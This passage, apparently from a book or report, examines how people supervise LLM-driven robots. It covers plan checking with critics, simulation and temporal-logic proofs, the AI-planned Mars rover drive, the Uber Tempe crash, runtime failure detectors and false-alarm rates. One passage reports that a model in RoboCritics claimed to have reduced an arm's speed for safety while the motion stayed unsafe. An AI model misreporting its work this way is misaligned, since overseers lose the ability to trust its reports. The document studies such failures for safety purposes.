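### Adding a voice command to a robot puppet

Speech can also be added to an interface that relies mainly on gesture. Zhang, Orthmann and colleagues (2025), in *Gesture First, LLM-Assisted Voice Complement*, tested an augmented-reality "puppeteer", in which a headset displays a virtual robot arm. The user pinches a sphere at the end of this arm and moves it, and a real arm follows at once. The user's other hand opens and closes the gripper. Users have no plan to read in advance, so they can correct a movement only while the robot is making it.

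In the voice version, the user says the wake word "Blueberry" and then a command such as "move to red". The software compares the command with stored phrases and, if none match, passes it to a small language model. The arm then moves to the red cube by itself. In the experiment, people used a voice command for this first move and gestures for everything afterwards.

The 40 participants with usable data had up to five minutes to move six cubes to matching coloured squares. They placed 4.6 cubes on average with gestures alone and 3.6 with the added voice command (p < 0.05). Most participants reached the time limit in the voice version, while the average time with gestures alone was 261 seconds. Participants were also more satisfied with the gesture-only version, though they found it more physically demanding.

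Speech recognition was slow and had trouble with some accents. The headset showed no message when it failed to detect a command, so users couldn't tell whether to wait or repeat it. One participant found it confusing to let go of the virtual arm, speak and then take hold again. Zhang and colleagues point out that these delays and the switching between hand and voice may explain the result better than any weakness of speech itself. A spoken command for a long, routine movement might still save time if the software recognised it quickly.

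They also suggest that voice evened out the difference between people with and without robotics experience, since both groups took nearly 300 seconds with it. But the time limit was 300 seconds, which would have hidden any difference between people who ran out of time. The reported times for gestures alone are also inconsistent. The two groups' averages, 195 and 231 seconds, are both below the overall average of 261, which is impossible if all three figures describe the same people.

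### How errors add up across four translations

An order to the table-clearing robot goes through four translations, from the supervisor's intention to a sentence, then to a task plan, to parameters and to motor commands. If each translation is accurate 95% of the time and errors are independent, all four are accurate 0.95⁴ of the time, or about 81%.

Suppose the supervisor checks one layer, catching and repairing 80% of the errors made up to that point. The numbers are illustrative, although 80% is close to the 82% that Valadez and colleagues measured.

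| Where the supervisor checks | Correct before the check | Correct after the check | Correct after all four translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | – | – | 81% |
| Task plan, after the second translation | 90.3% | 98.1% | 88% |
| Parameters, after the third translation | 85.7% | 97.1% | 92% |

By the time the supervisor checks the task plan, 9.75% of orders are wrong. The check repairs 80% of these, which leaves 98.05% of orders correct. Two unchecked translations follow and reduce this to 88% (0.9805 × 0.95²). Checking the parameters gives a better result because the supervisor can also catch errors from the third translation, and only one more follows.

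Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because one vague sentence can cause errors in several translations at once. Errors may therefore be concentrated in a few difficult orders. If they all fell on the same 5% of orders, the other 95% would be right without any check. The calculation also assumes that the supervisor never spoils a correct plan and catches every kind of error equally well. But a supervisor who forgot to mention the wine glasses may also forget them when reading the plan.

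The later check loses its advantage if people are much worse at finding errors in lower layers. A supervisor who catches only 40% of the errors in the parameters ends up with 87%, slightly worse than one who checks the task plan and catches 80% of the errors there. The two checks are equally good when the supervisor catches 52% of the parameter errors. None of these studies measured how well people find errors at each layer of a robot's plan, but the wrong bowl is easier to spot in a list of four actions than in 26 lines of low-level primitives.

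A supervisor and software can also divide the checking, as in *SHRIMP*, where software looks for misplaced grasps and collisions. If the supervisor catches 80% of the errors in the task plan and software then catches 80% of the errors in the parameters, 92% of orders come out right, the same as if the supervisor checked both equally well. However, only the supervisor can notice that the plan names the wrong bowl.

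## Checking a plan before the robot moves

A mistake in a plan is cheapest to correct before the robot moves. The supervisor can read the plan, have software criticise it, run it in simulation, or have a program prove that it obeys a stated rule. Each check takes more preparation than the one before and lets different errors through. Suppose the robot at the dining table also has to pour water:

| Check | An error it can catch | An error that passes |
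|---|---|---|
| Reading | The plan puts a wine glass in the basket | The cup is upside down, and the plan doesn't mention it |
| Software critics | The arm moves too fast | The arm moves the wrong bowl at a safe speed |
| Simulation | A stacked cup rolls off the table | A wet bowl slips, because the simulated one is dry |
| Proof | The robot could pour before the cup is upright | The cup is upright but has a lid on |

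### Reading the plan, and asking a model to criticise it

A missing step in a plan is harder to notice than an unnecessary or misplaced one, because the reader has no wrong step to see. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) gives the example of a robot's plan for making tea. The robot checks a timer, heats water, gets a cup ready, pours the tea, adds sugar, stirs, pours the tea again and serves it. Most readers will notice that the robot pours twice, but it is easier to overlook that the plan has no step for adding tea.

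Their program looks for all three kinds of error. A language model first translates the task into a logical formula. It then checks each action together with its neighbours, and keeps, moves or deletes the action, or inserts a missing step. The program repeats this until the plan stops changing. In the example, it adds a tea bag and removes the second pour. But the corrected plan still checks a timer that no step has set, and it serves the tea with the bag in the cup.

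Grigorev and colleagues tested the program on household plans written by a very small language model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. They compared each plan with a reference plan and counted the differences.

| Average errors per plan | Missing actions | Extra actions | Order errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 10.28 | 9.14 | 16.48 |
| After checking by the same small model | 11.18 | 9.13 | 15.12 |
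| After checking by Claude | 10.17 | 8.32 | 9.47 |
| After checking by Claude, without the formula | 10.25 | 8.25 | 9.80 |

With Claude as the checker, order errors fell by more than 40%, but the number of missing actions hardly changed. With the small model, the number of missing actions rose. Part of the fall in order errors may come from how they were counted. The measure compares each plan with a reference plan position by position, so deleting a repeated step can lower the count even if the remaining steps are still in the wrong order. A sensible plan that differs from the reference also counts as wrong.

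The formula contributed little. For the task "heat water, add tea, serve", it requires only that each step happen at some point, so a plan that serves the tea first would also satisfy it.

### Critics that inspect the movement

A plan can look sensible as a list while the arm swings through the place where a guest is sitting. Kim, White and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCritics*, therefore check the movement itself. The user describes a task in a chat, the language model GPT-4o writes a program, and software computes the arm's path. Five critics, which are small programs based on robotics expertise, then examine this path:

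- The space critic warns if the arm sweeps through more than half of its permitted workspace.
- The collision critic measures the distance between the gripper and the objects.
- The speed critic looks for parts of the arm that move too fast.
- The pose critic looks for "spearing", when the gripper moves quickly in the direction its fingers point.
- The pinch-point critic looks for narrow gaps between parts of the arm, where a hand could get caught.

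The speed critic divides the distance a part moves between two time steps by the elapsed time. If the wrist moves 6 cm in 0.05 seconds (illustrative figures), its speed is 1.2 metres per second, which is above the recommended limit of 1, so the critic issues a warning. The user can press a "Fix" button to send the warning to the language model for a revision.

Including the critics' rules in the prompt worked less well than using separate critics. With only the rules, the model stopped after 2.3 attempts on average, and its programs scored 6.3 out of 10. With separate critics, it used all five permitted attempts and scored 7.7. When it had only the rules, the model often wrote that it had reduced the speed for safety, although the movement was still unsafe. The results show a tie on one of the three tasks, although Kim and colleagues write that the separate critics did better on all of them.

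They also had 18 people program a real arm, some with the critics and some without. The critics raised the average score from 5.56 to 6.78 on a recycling task and from 5.44 to 6.67 on a sorting task. On the hardest task, preparing breakfast, the difference was larger (3.89 without the critics and 5.56 with them) but not statistically significant.

The same five critics produced these scores, so one group could see and correct the faults that would lower its score. The score also ignores whether the robot completes the task, and most of the critics have nothing to flag when an arm barely moves. One participant's robot got stuck because the automatic fixes kept it from touching an object it should have moved over. Another participant applied fixes without studying them, assuming that "if it fixed the code, it'll work".

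Neither the rules in the prompt nor the separate critics reliably removed pinch points. The critics' only information about objects also comes from a fixed description of the scene, so a candle missing from that description triggers no warning.

### Simulating two drives on Mars

A simulation can also show what happens to the objects a robot moves, as in *SHRIMP*, or how a vehicle behaves on difficult ground. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used one in December 2025, when it first let an AI model plan a Mars rover's route. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the rover drove 210 metres on December 8 and 246 metres on December 10.

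Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how JPL's engineers first gave the model, Claude, data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude then examined orbital images and terrain slope data for hazards such as boulders and sand ripples. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a language for instructing rovers. Claude joined ten-metre segments into a route, criticised its own work and revised it.

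The engineers ran these commands through a digital twin of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables to confirm that the commands were compatible with the rover's software and to predict the rover's position and any hazards along the way. Checking so many variables makes the test thorough, but the simulated sand may still behave differently from the real sand.

The engineers made only minor changes to the route. At one point, it led through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Ground-level images, which Claude had not seen, showed these ripples more clearly, so the rover's drivers split the route more precisely there. Sand is a serious hazard for rovers; an earlier one, Spirit, got stuck in it in 2009 and never got out.

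People with an additional source of information made this correction, and neither JPL nor Anthropic mentions the simulation catching any errors. JPL writes that the AI used the same images and data as human planners, whereas Anthropic says it lacked the ground-level images. Both organisations took part in the demonstration, and neither account includes an independent evaluation. The engineers estimate that the method will halve planning time.

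Planners can't determine the rover's exact path before the drive, because its navigation system steers around obstacles between the waypoints. They therefore review its choices afterwards with a visualisation tool called Caspian. In JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, black lines in front of the rover show the paths it is considering at each moment, and pale blue lines mark its wheel tracks. The terrain is a height map made from data the rover collected during the drive. The visualisation lets planners see why the rover chose one path over another. For example, if it swerved around a rock that the orbital images did not show, they would know to allow for that rock next time.

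### Why this suits Mars better than a kitchen

At the time of the drives, a signal needed about 20 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars. On December 10, the rover took two and a half hours to drive 246 metres, an average of 1.6 metres a minute. It would have driven another 33 metres before a picture of a hazard reached Earth, and 33 more before an order to stop arrived. Since nobody can intervene in time, the engineers have to find mistakes before the drive.

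Rover operators can check a plan before the rover moves because the rocks will be in the same place the next day, nobody walks through the scene, and a team of specialists looks after a single rover. They also have reason to check, since they can't repair the rover if it gets stuck.

In a kitchen, the supervisor can stop the arm almost at once, and many mistakes do no more damage than breaking a bowl. The scene can also change during the check. Suppose guests move something on the table every five minutes on average, at random times. After a minute and a half, the longest that *SHRIMP* takes to write a plan, there is a 74% chance (e^(−1.5/5)) that the table is still as the camera recorded it. After a 20-minute check, the chance is only 2% (e^(−20/5)). A long simulation would then mostly test the plan against an outdated scene, and the supervisor would do better with a quick check and good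 warnings during the run.

### Proving that a plan obeys a rule

A simulation tests only the situations that somebody chooses to run. A proof covers every situation that a model of the robot and its surroundings allows, but the software needs the rule in a form it can process. Many researchers use linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds statements about time to ordinary logic. Its main operators are G for "always", F for "at some point" and U for "until". The symbol ¬ means "not". One way to write "never pour before the cup is upright" is:

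¬pour U upright

The rule is that the robot must not pour until the cup is upright. A program called a model checker searches every state the plan can lead to for a violation. If the plan is to pick up the jug, pour, and then turn the cup upright, the checker finds a state in which the robot is pouring and the cup has never been upright, so it rejects the plan.

This formula differs slightly from the English rule. U also requires the cup to become upright eventually, so a robot that leaves the jug and cup alone breaks the rule. A weaker version, W, doesn't have this requirement. Both versions restrict pouring only until the cup is upright for the first time. If the cup then falls over, the robot may pour water onto the table. To prevent this, the rule has to require the cup to be upright whenever the robot pours.

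| Formula | Robot pours into a cup that was never upright | Robot never pours, cup stays on its side | Cup is set upright, falls over, and robot pours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬pour U upright | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| ¬pour W upright | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| G (pour → upright) | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |

The third formula comes closest to what most people would want. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) found that even experienced LTL users may confuse U with W.

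### Approving the formula in English

Few supervisors can read these formulas, so some systems translate them back into English. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, describes a dialogue of this kind in a robot system called LIMP. One of the instructions is "Bring the green plush toy to the whiteboard in front of it". A language model turns it into a formula, and LIMP asks for approval in two stages:

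1. It lists the objects: the green plush toy, and the whiteboard in front of the green plush toy. The user answers yes or no.
2. It lists four subgoals in order. The first is to be near the toy without having picked it up, and the last is to have released it at the whiteboard. The user again answers yes or no.

A user who says no can explain the mistake, and the model writes a new formula. LIMP waits until after this step to look for a plan that satisfies the formula.

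Software produces the English by fixed rules, replacing each logical symbol with a phrase. The sentences are clumsy, but they reproduce any oddities in the formula, which a language model might hide.

However, the dialogue can't expose an ambiguity if the same words fit both what the user meant and what the software selected. LIMP interprets "in front of" relative to the origin of its map, while the user may be thinking of the toy's front or of their own position. "The whiteboard in front of the toy" could therefore be one whiteboard for the user and another for LIMP. LIMP also has a 3D view of the objects it has located, where the user could notice the difference.

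In tests with 37 instructions that involved complicated sequences, LIMP put its subgoals in the intended order 76% of the time before any human correction, so users would have had reason to object fairly often. These tests used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes.

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) gives users more control, although it plans everyday activities such as a dinner party instead of a robot's movements. Language models extract rules from the user's request, turn them into formulas and translate them back into English. The user ticks the correct rules and sets a slider for how strictly each one applies. A model checker then compares the plan with the rules and lists any it breaks. The language model gets up to three attempts to produce a valid plan.

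VeriPlan's sliders would be risky on a robot. VeriPlan checks a plan against only a sample of the rules, and a rule with a lower slider setting is less likely to be included. If a rule is left out, the plan can break it without a warning. One participant, who was planning how to escort patients through a hospital, gave a setting of 70% to the rule that nobody may travel alone, because they wanted "to negotiate". Four of the 12 participants were unclear about what the percentages did.

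### Do people notice a wrong formula?

Lee and colleagues' list of examples pairs a sentence that reads well with a formula that appears to be wrong. According to the sentence, a cleaning robot continues until it has finished or its battery has run out. In the formula, it continues until it has finished or its battery has *not* run out. If the battery is charged, this condition is true from the start, so the robot doesn't have to clean at all.

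Another example has a formula that is too strict. It translates the sentence that the meatballs can't be cooked until the ingredients are properly mixed. Read literally, the formula allows the cook to brown the meatballs only while the mixing is still going on, so the checker would reject a plan that mixes first and browns afterwards. A user would probably notice this error because the rejected plan is obviously right, but the formula for the cleaning robot triggers no warning even when the robot stops early.

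*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) uses the term "silent failures" for formulas that are grammatically valid but have the wrong meaning, and gives examples from aerospace requirements. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that over 90% of the LTL formulas that language models write are grammatically valid, but it found no study of open-ended tasks in which fewer than 10% had the wrong meaning. If each rule has a 90% chance of being right and errors are independent, a set of ten rules for a kitchen has only a 35% chance of being entirely right (0.9¹⁰).

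People notice some errors. When Lee and colleagues removed the step for reviewing the rules, five of the 12 participants gave up after at most two attempts because the system had misunderstood their rules. Participants rated the plans' quality significantly higher with the full system. But the study measured their impressions, not how many wrong rules they approved, so errors that nobody noticed would not show up in the results.

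Showing people the formula itself is not a reliable solution. *STL* (2023) concludes from tests with people that temporal-logic rules are not inherently easy to interpret, and that experts overestimate how easy they are.

The English translation is more useful if the model writing it doesn't know what the user asked for, because a model that knows can write what the user expects, whatever the formula means. In *claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026), one model translates a formula into English without seeing the original requirement, and a second model judges whether the translation and the requirement have the same meaning. On 3,234 requirements and their formal versions, this improved macro recall, an average of how well the method recognises each type of case, by 8 to 10 percentage points over a single model that saw the requirement and the formula together. The judge was a model, so the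 result doesn't show how well a person would do in its place.

Supervisors could also look at examples of what a formula allows. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) recommends showing timelines alongside plain-language explanations. A supervisor might read "The robot does not pour until the cup is upright" without noticing that the cup doesn't have to stay upright. A timeline in which the cup is upright, falls over, and then the robot pours would make this clear.

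### What the model of the world leaves out

Each check compares the plan with a description of the world, such as a list of objects, a simulated scene or the reader's own idea of the room, so it misses anything the description omits. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) notes that even a formally valid plan can fail to provide the safety the user intended if its assumptions about the surroundings are wrong. A proof that the arm never touches a glass covers only the glasses in the model. If the camera never captured the space behind the bread basket, that space may look empty on the map even if something is there.

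The robot's own work can also make a complete description wrong. LIMP assumes that its map doesn't change. Quartey gives the example of a robot that moves a ball from under a garden table to a spot beside a conifer. If the robot were then told to put the ball on the table and still used the old map, it would look under the table, and its plan would pass a check against that map.

A second system in the dissertation, REALM, updates the map with the expected result of each action. Quartey tested it with simulated plans and artificial images, and notes that observation must still confirm the expected results. If the robot fails to grasp the ball and nobody notices, the map will show the ball beside the conifer while it is still under the table, and the next plan will pass its checks against the wrong map.

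## Watching the robot and noticing failures

Once the robot is moving, the supervisor has to notice when it departs from the plan or when the plan no longer fits the scene. This requires four kinds of information, and a camera image of the arm doesn't reliably provide any of them.

| What the supervisor needs to know | Example at the table | How an interface can show it |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot perceives | It has classified a wine glass as a cup | Labels drawn over the camera image |
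| What it is about to do | The arm will pass over a lit candle | The next step and the planned path |
| Which mode it is in | It is following its own plan and ignoring the joystick | A permanent label, and a sound at every change |
| How sure it is | It gives "cup" a probability of only 55% | Both candidates: "cup or glass" |

### Situation awareness and mode errors

Someone watching a robot needs situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley divided into three levels in 1995: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and predicting what will happen next. For example, a supervisor reads that the gripper has closed completely, understands that it has missed the bowl, and predicts that the robot will carry nothing to the basket.

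People can fail at the first level even when the information is in front of them. In December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami were busy with a landing-gear light that had not come on. The autopilot stopped holding the altitude, probably because a pilot had bumped the control column, and the aircraft began to sink slowly. The altimeters showed the descent and a chime sounded, but nobody reacted until seconds before the crash, which killed about 100 people.

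A mode error is an action that would be correct in one state of the machine but is wrong in its current one. On early Airbus A320s, pilots used the same knob to set either the angle of descent or the vertical speed. In January 1992, the crew of an Air Inter flight approaching Strasbourg probably entered 33 to get an angle of 3.3 degrees. In vertical-speed mode, 33 meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, about four times as fast as they intended. The aircraft hit a mountain and 87 people died. The two settings looked the same on the display except for little more than a decimal point, and Airbus later changed the display to show vertical speeds with four digits.

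Supervisors can make the same mistake with a robot when one joystick has several uses. If the joystick raises the gripper in one mode and tilts it in another, a supervisor who means to lift a bowl of soup may pour the soup out.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and a person in the driver's seat had the job of watching it and taking over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, calls this person the operator. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

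| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her, but classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Is looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and finally "bicycle" | Is looking down |
| 1.5 | Places an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Is looking down |
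| 1.2 | Can no longer steer around her, and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator takes over | Turns the steering wheel |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The software had tracked her for over five seconds without predicting that she would cross the car's path. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't calculate which way she was moving. It also wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

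A tablet in Uber's car displayed the route and the car's movement, and the operator could use it to mark unusual events. The software repeatedly reclassified what it had detected, a sign that it was unsure, but this triggered no alert. When it recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it waited another second before sounding an alert. Uber had introduced the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The company relied on the operator to intervene during that second, but the car gave her no signal that it was suppressing its response.

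An alert at the start of the suppression would probably have come too late. About 19 minutes earlier, the car had warned the operator that it was handing over control, and she took control three seconds later. If she had responded as quickly to an alert at the first detection, she would have had 2.6 seconds, or about 50 metres, in which to stop. The car could have stopped in about 22 metres at the braking rate police calculated for that road. But at the first detection, the software classified the pedestrian as a vehicle outside the car's path, and an alert for every such vehicle would sound almost constantly.

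The Volvo's collision warning might have offered a workable compromise, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself. In a simulation by Volvo, the warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and automatic braking began 1.4 seconds before. Braking alone prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and reduced the car's speed to under 10 mph in the other three. However, Volvo was testing its own product and assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

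The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The operator told investigators that she had been paying attention to the tablet. According to phone records, she was streaming a television show. The tablet recorded no interaction in the 19 minutes before the crash. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone.

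She also had little reason to expect trouble. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that nearly always works. Bainbridge had warned about this situation. Uber made it harder to stay alert by removing the second operator from its cars, and it rarely reviewed the recordings that would have shown operators looking away. After the crash, it brought back the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

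### Reaching a supervisor who is looking elsewhere

A better display on the tablet would not have helped while the operator was looking at something else. Sound and touch can reach a supervisor who is looking away. *Alternative Interfaces for Human-initiated Natural Language Communication and Robot-initiated Haptic Feedback* (Bennie, Casey and colleagues, 2024) describes a sound interface and a touch interface built for Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot.

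With the first, the supervisor wears a headset and asks about the robot's battery, errors or current task. A language model answers from status data that the software adds to each prompt. More than ten people, about half of whom had never worked with robots, tried it, and they could all get information without learning the graphical interface. But the answers were sometimes slow, mainly because the model ran on a remote server. This kind of speech also doesn't help with a failure that nobody suspects, because the supervisor has to think to ask.

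The second interface is a forearm band with ten vibrating motors, nine in a square grid on top and one underneath. The supervisor assigns a vibration pattern to each event, such as an error, an emergency stop or an idle robot. The supervisor can use the band to monitor up to four robots, and the pattern for a more important event interrupts the pattern for a less important one. All six people who tried the band quickly noticed when an event had happened, but some couldn't tell which event it was.

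Bennie and colleagues asked three people to name seven patterns produced by a grid of motors on the forearm. They got 15 of 21 right, where guessing would average three. All three recognised a pulse from the top centre motor, a pulse from the bottom one, and a movement around the arm. For the four patterns that used larger parts of the grid, only six of 12 answers were correct. This may be because the motors were 40 mm apart, slightly less than the 41 mm that the paper gives as the smallest distance people can distinguish on the forearm. The participants had also never felt the patterns before the test, so practice might improve the result.

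The numbers are only a rough guide because they come from so few people, but touch seems suited to signalling two or three urgent events, with the details left to a screen or a voice. Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues (2018) combined a status display with a conversational program that operators could ask about faults and progress. In *Keep Me in the Loop*, they report that this helped operators maintain situation awareness.

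### How a failure detector works

A vibrating band can signal an error only if software has detected one. Errors are hard to detect when a vision-language-action model controls the robot, because the model has no plan to compare the movement with and the robot can keep moving smoothly after missing a grasp. A failure detector estimates during the run whether the robot is probably failing.

*SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that uses the model's internal activity. Each time the model computes a movement, it first produces a long list of numbers, and these tend to differ between successful and failing runs. SAFE works in three steps:

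1. Developers record successful and failed runs and label each one as a whole. They don't need to mark when a failure began.
2. They train a small neural network to turn the internal numbers into a failure score. In one version of SAFE, the network rates every step between 0 and 1 and adds up the ratings, so the score grows faster when the run looks bad.
3. They set a threshold for each moment of the run, using the scores of other successful runs. If the score crosses the threshold, SAFE raises an alarm.

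The third step uses conformal prediction. The developer chooses an acceptable rate of false alarms, such as 15%, and the method sets the thresholds so that at most 15% of successful runs should ever cross them. For example, if successful runs have an average score of 12 after 100 steps and the method adds a margin of 5, the threshold at that point is 17, so a run that reaches 18 triggers an alarm.

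This guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the ones used to set the thresholds. When the robots attempted new tasks, SAFE exceeded the chosen false-alarm rate in three of five test settings. A household robot often faces new tasks, so its owner can't rely on that rate.

### Failures caught, false alarms and warning time

The SAFE paper measures accuracy as the probability that a failed run scores higher than a successful one, where 50% is no better than chance. The version that adds up ratings reached an average of 78% on new tasks in simulation. On a real arm, it reached only 64% on new tasks, compared with 87% on tasks from its training.

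*Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) tested this version of SAFE against a competing method. On LIBERO, the set of simulated household tasks, SAFE caught 70% of failures and wrongly flagged 18% of successful runs. On the variant LIBERO-PRO, it caught 90% of failures and wrongly flagged 11% of successful runs.

An alarm is more useful if it comes before the damage. People watched recordings of failed runs and marked when they would have intervened, and SAFE often raised the alarm earlier. With one robot model, it flagged 40% of failures right after the first step. Nothing has gone wrong by then, so a supervisor who looks at the robot will see no reason for the alarm and may dismiss it.

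A stricter limit on false alarms delays the warning. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) set the limit at 5% and measured the share of failures SAFE had caught at successive points of a run. SAFE's other version, which processes the internal numbers as a sequence, had caught 11% at the first point and 72% at the last.

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) count a detection only if it comes by the time the failure starts. They trained their detector, VLA-TuG, on the part of each failed run before the mistake, because later steps show what failure looks like, not what leads to it. A detector's score is the share of failures it catches in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. When a simulated robot had to use an entirely new skill, VLA-TuG scored 39% and another detector, SAFE,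 scored 30%. On new tasks with a real robot, VLA-TuG scored 26% and SAFE 25%. Random alarms could score up to 20%, so neither detector gives dependable early warning on new real-robot tasks.

Other detectors do better in simulation. *FailureSpot* (2026) reports alarms before the average time at which failures began. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) compares two versions of a monitor, the better of which caught 99% of failures with 3% false alarms. It typically raised the alarm 10 steps after the failure had begun, while the other took 25. If the robot takes 20 steps a second, these delays are 0.5 and 1.25 seconds. Either delay is short enough to stop a robot from carrying an empty gripper to the basket, but too long to save a falling bowl.

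### Asking a vision-language model whether the robot is failing

Developers can also send camera images to a vision-language model and ask whether the task is going well. The model can describe the problem in words and doesn't need access to the robot's internal numbers. However, *ReAP* (2026) points out that many such monitors use models with billions of parameters and need far more computing than detectors that check every step. SAFE, one such detector, adds less than a millisecond to each step. According to *ReAP*, vision-language models still have difficulty with small visual differences between success and failure, such as a gripper that closes just beside the rim of a bowl.

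A monitor that checks more often can still raise false alarms. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) tests models that watch household robots for unsafe actions. At one image per second, the paper's own monitor often missed the moment for a warning, because hazards typically develop within a second. At ten images per second, it had a false-trigger rate of 28.5% and a lower overall safety score than at five.

A vision-language model may still detect failures that leave no trace in the robot's internal activity. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes a detector that looks for unusual internal values and for contradictions between successive movements. It can miss a robot that confidently stops too early or ignores the instruction, as the robots tested by Fang and colleagues often did. If the supervisor asks for the green bowl and the arm moves steadily towards the blue one, the internal detector may find nothing unusual,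 but a vision-language model might detect the error by comparing the picture with the instruction.

The internal detector can therefore check every step, and the vision-language model can examine the scene whenever the detector raises an alarm. The model should also check the scene at fixed points, such as just before each grasp, because the detector doesn't raise an alarm when the robot makes a mistake confidently.

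### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 2% of a robot's runs fail, and a detector catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of good runs. Out of 1,000 runs, 20 fail and the detector catches 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 good runs. Only 18 of the 116 alarms are real, or about 16%.

In general, the share of real alarms depends on three numbers, the failure rate *f*, the share of failures caught *c* and the share of good runs wrongly flagged *w*:

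share of real alarms = *f* × *c* / (*f* × *c* + (1 − *f*) × *w*)

| Per 1,000 runs (illustrative) | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector as above | 18 | 98 | 15.5% |
| It catches every failure | 20 | 98 | 16.9% |
| It flags only 1% of good runs | 18 | 9.8 | 64.7% |
| 10% of runs fail instead of 2% | 90 | 90 | 50% |

Reducing false alarms greatly raises the share of alarms that are real, but catching the last two failures hardly changes it. The last row shows that the same detector has a higher share when the robot fails more often. Researchers need many failures to test a detector, so the shares they publish can be higher than a more reliable robot would give. Podolinsky and colleagues calculate that at least 58 to 71% of their alarms are real. By the formula, the figures for their loosest setting, which allows 50% false alarms, require at least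 about 40% of runs to fail. With a robot that fails in 2% of runs, the share would be much lower.

At 30 seconds per alarm, the 98 false ones take up 49 minutes of the supervisor's time and the 18 real ones only 9. False alarms also change how people respond. In an experiment published in 1995, James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton found that for about nine in ten participants, the share of alarms they responded to roughly matched the share that were true. A supervisor who did this with the detector above, and had no other way to tell real alarms from false ones, would respond to about three of the 18 real alarms and so deal with only about 14% of all failures, even though the detector catches 90%.

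### What designers can do about false alarms

The simplest remedy is to raise the threshold, which reduces false alarms, but the detector then misses more failures or catches them later. Designers therefore need to know whether the detector can catch enough failures in time without raising too many false alarms. The calibration method of Podolinsky and colleagues takes a maximum rate of false alarms and a minimum share of failures caught in time, and returns no threshold if it can't support both targets. This happened in 4 to 7 of 14 test runs, depending on the targets. When the method returns no threshold, the developer learns before the robot is in use that the detector isn't good enough.

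A second check can filter the alarms before they reach the supervisor. Suppose a vision-language model confirms 90% of the real alarms and 30% of the false ones (again illustrative). The supervisor then receives about 46 alarms instead of 116, and 36% of them are real (about 16 real and 29 false). But the system now misses about four of the 20 failures instead of two.

Designers can also help supervisors judge an alarm faster. Podolinsky and colleagues trained VLA-TuG to predict the type of failure, such as a bad grasp or a lack of progress. Its top prediction is often wrong, so they suggest basing the response on the riskiest of the three most likely types. An interface could show these three types next to a recording of the last few seconds, so that the supervisor could quickly dismiss a false alarm.

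Alarms can interrupt the operator more or less, depending on how serious the possible failure is. A possible missed grasp of a plastic cup can appear as a small mark on the screen, while a possible collision with a person should stop the arm and sound a tone. By contrast, when Uber's system detected a possible emergency, it delayed both the braking and the alert until the detection was more certain. There was a reason to delay the manoeuvre, since a sudden swerve in traffic is dangerous if the alarm is false, but an unnecessary tone would only have made the operator look up.

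## Answering the robot's questions

A failure detector reacts when a run is probably going wrong. Some robots instead ask for help before they act, for example when they can't tell which of two bowls the supervisor means. The supervisor then doesn't have to spot the problem, but the designer has to decide how unsure the robot must be before it asks. If it asks too rarely, it will sometimes put away the wrong bowl, but if it asks about every dish, it saves the supervisor little work.

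### How KnowNo decides when to ask

A robot could ask whenever its language model's confidence in the best option falls below a fixed level, such as 80%. But language models can be confident and wrong, so this level doesn't tell the supervisor how often the robot will make a mistake. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, instead derive the level from the model's record on past tasks. Their method, KnowNo, uses conformal prediction, the technique that also sets SAFE's alarm thresholds. The preparation has four steps:

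1. The developers collect N example tasks and label the correct next step in each.
2. For every task, the language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is correct. The probability it assigns to each letter is its confidence in that option.
3. The software gives each task a score, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct option. A high score means that the model gave the right answer a low probability.
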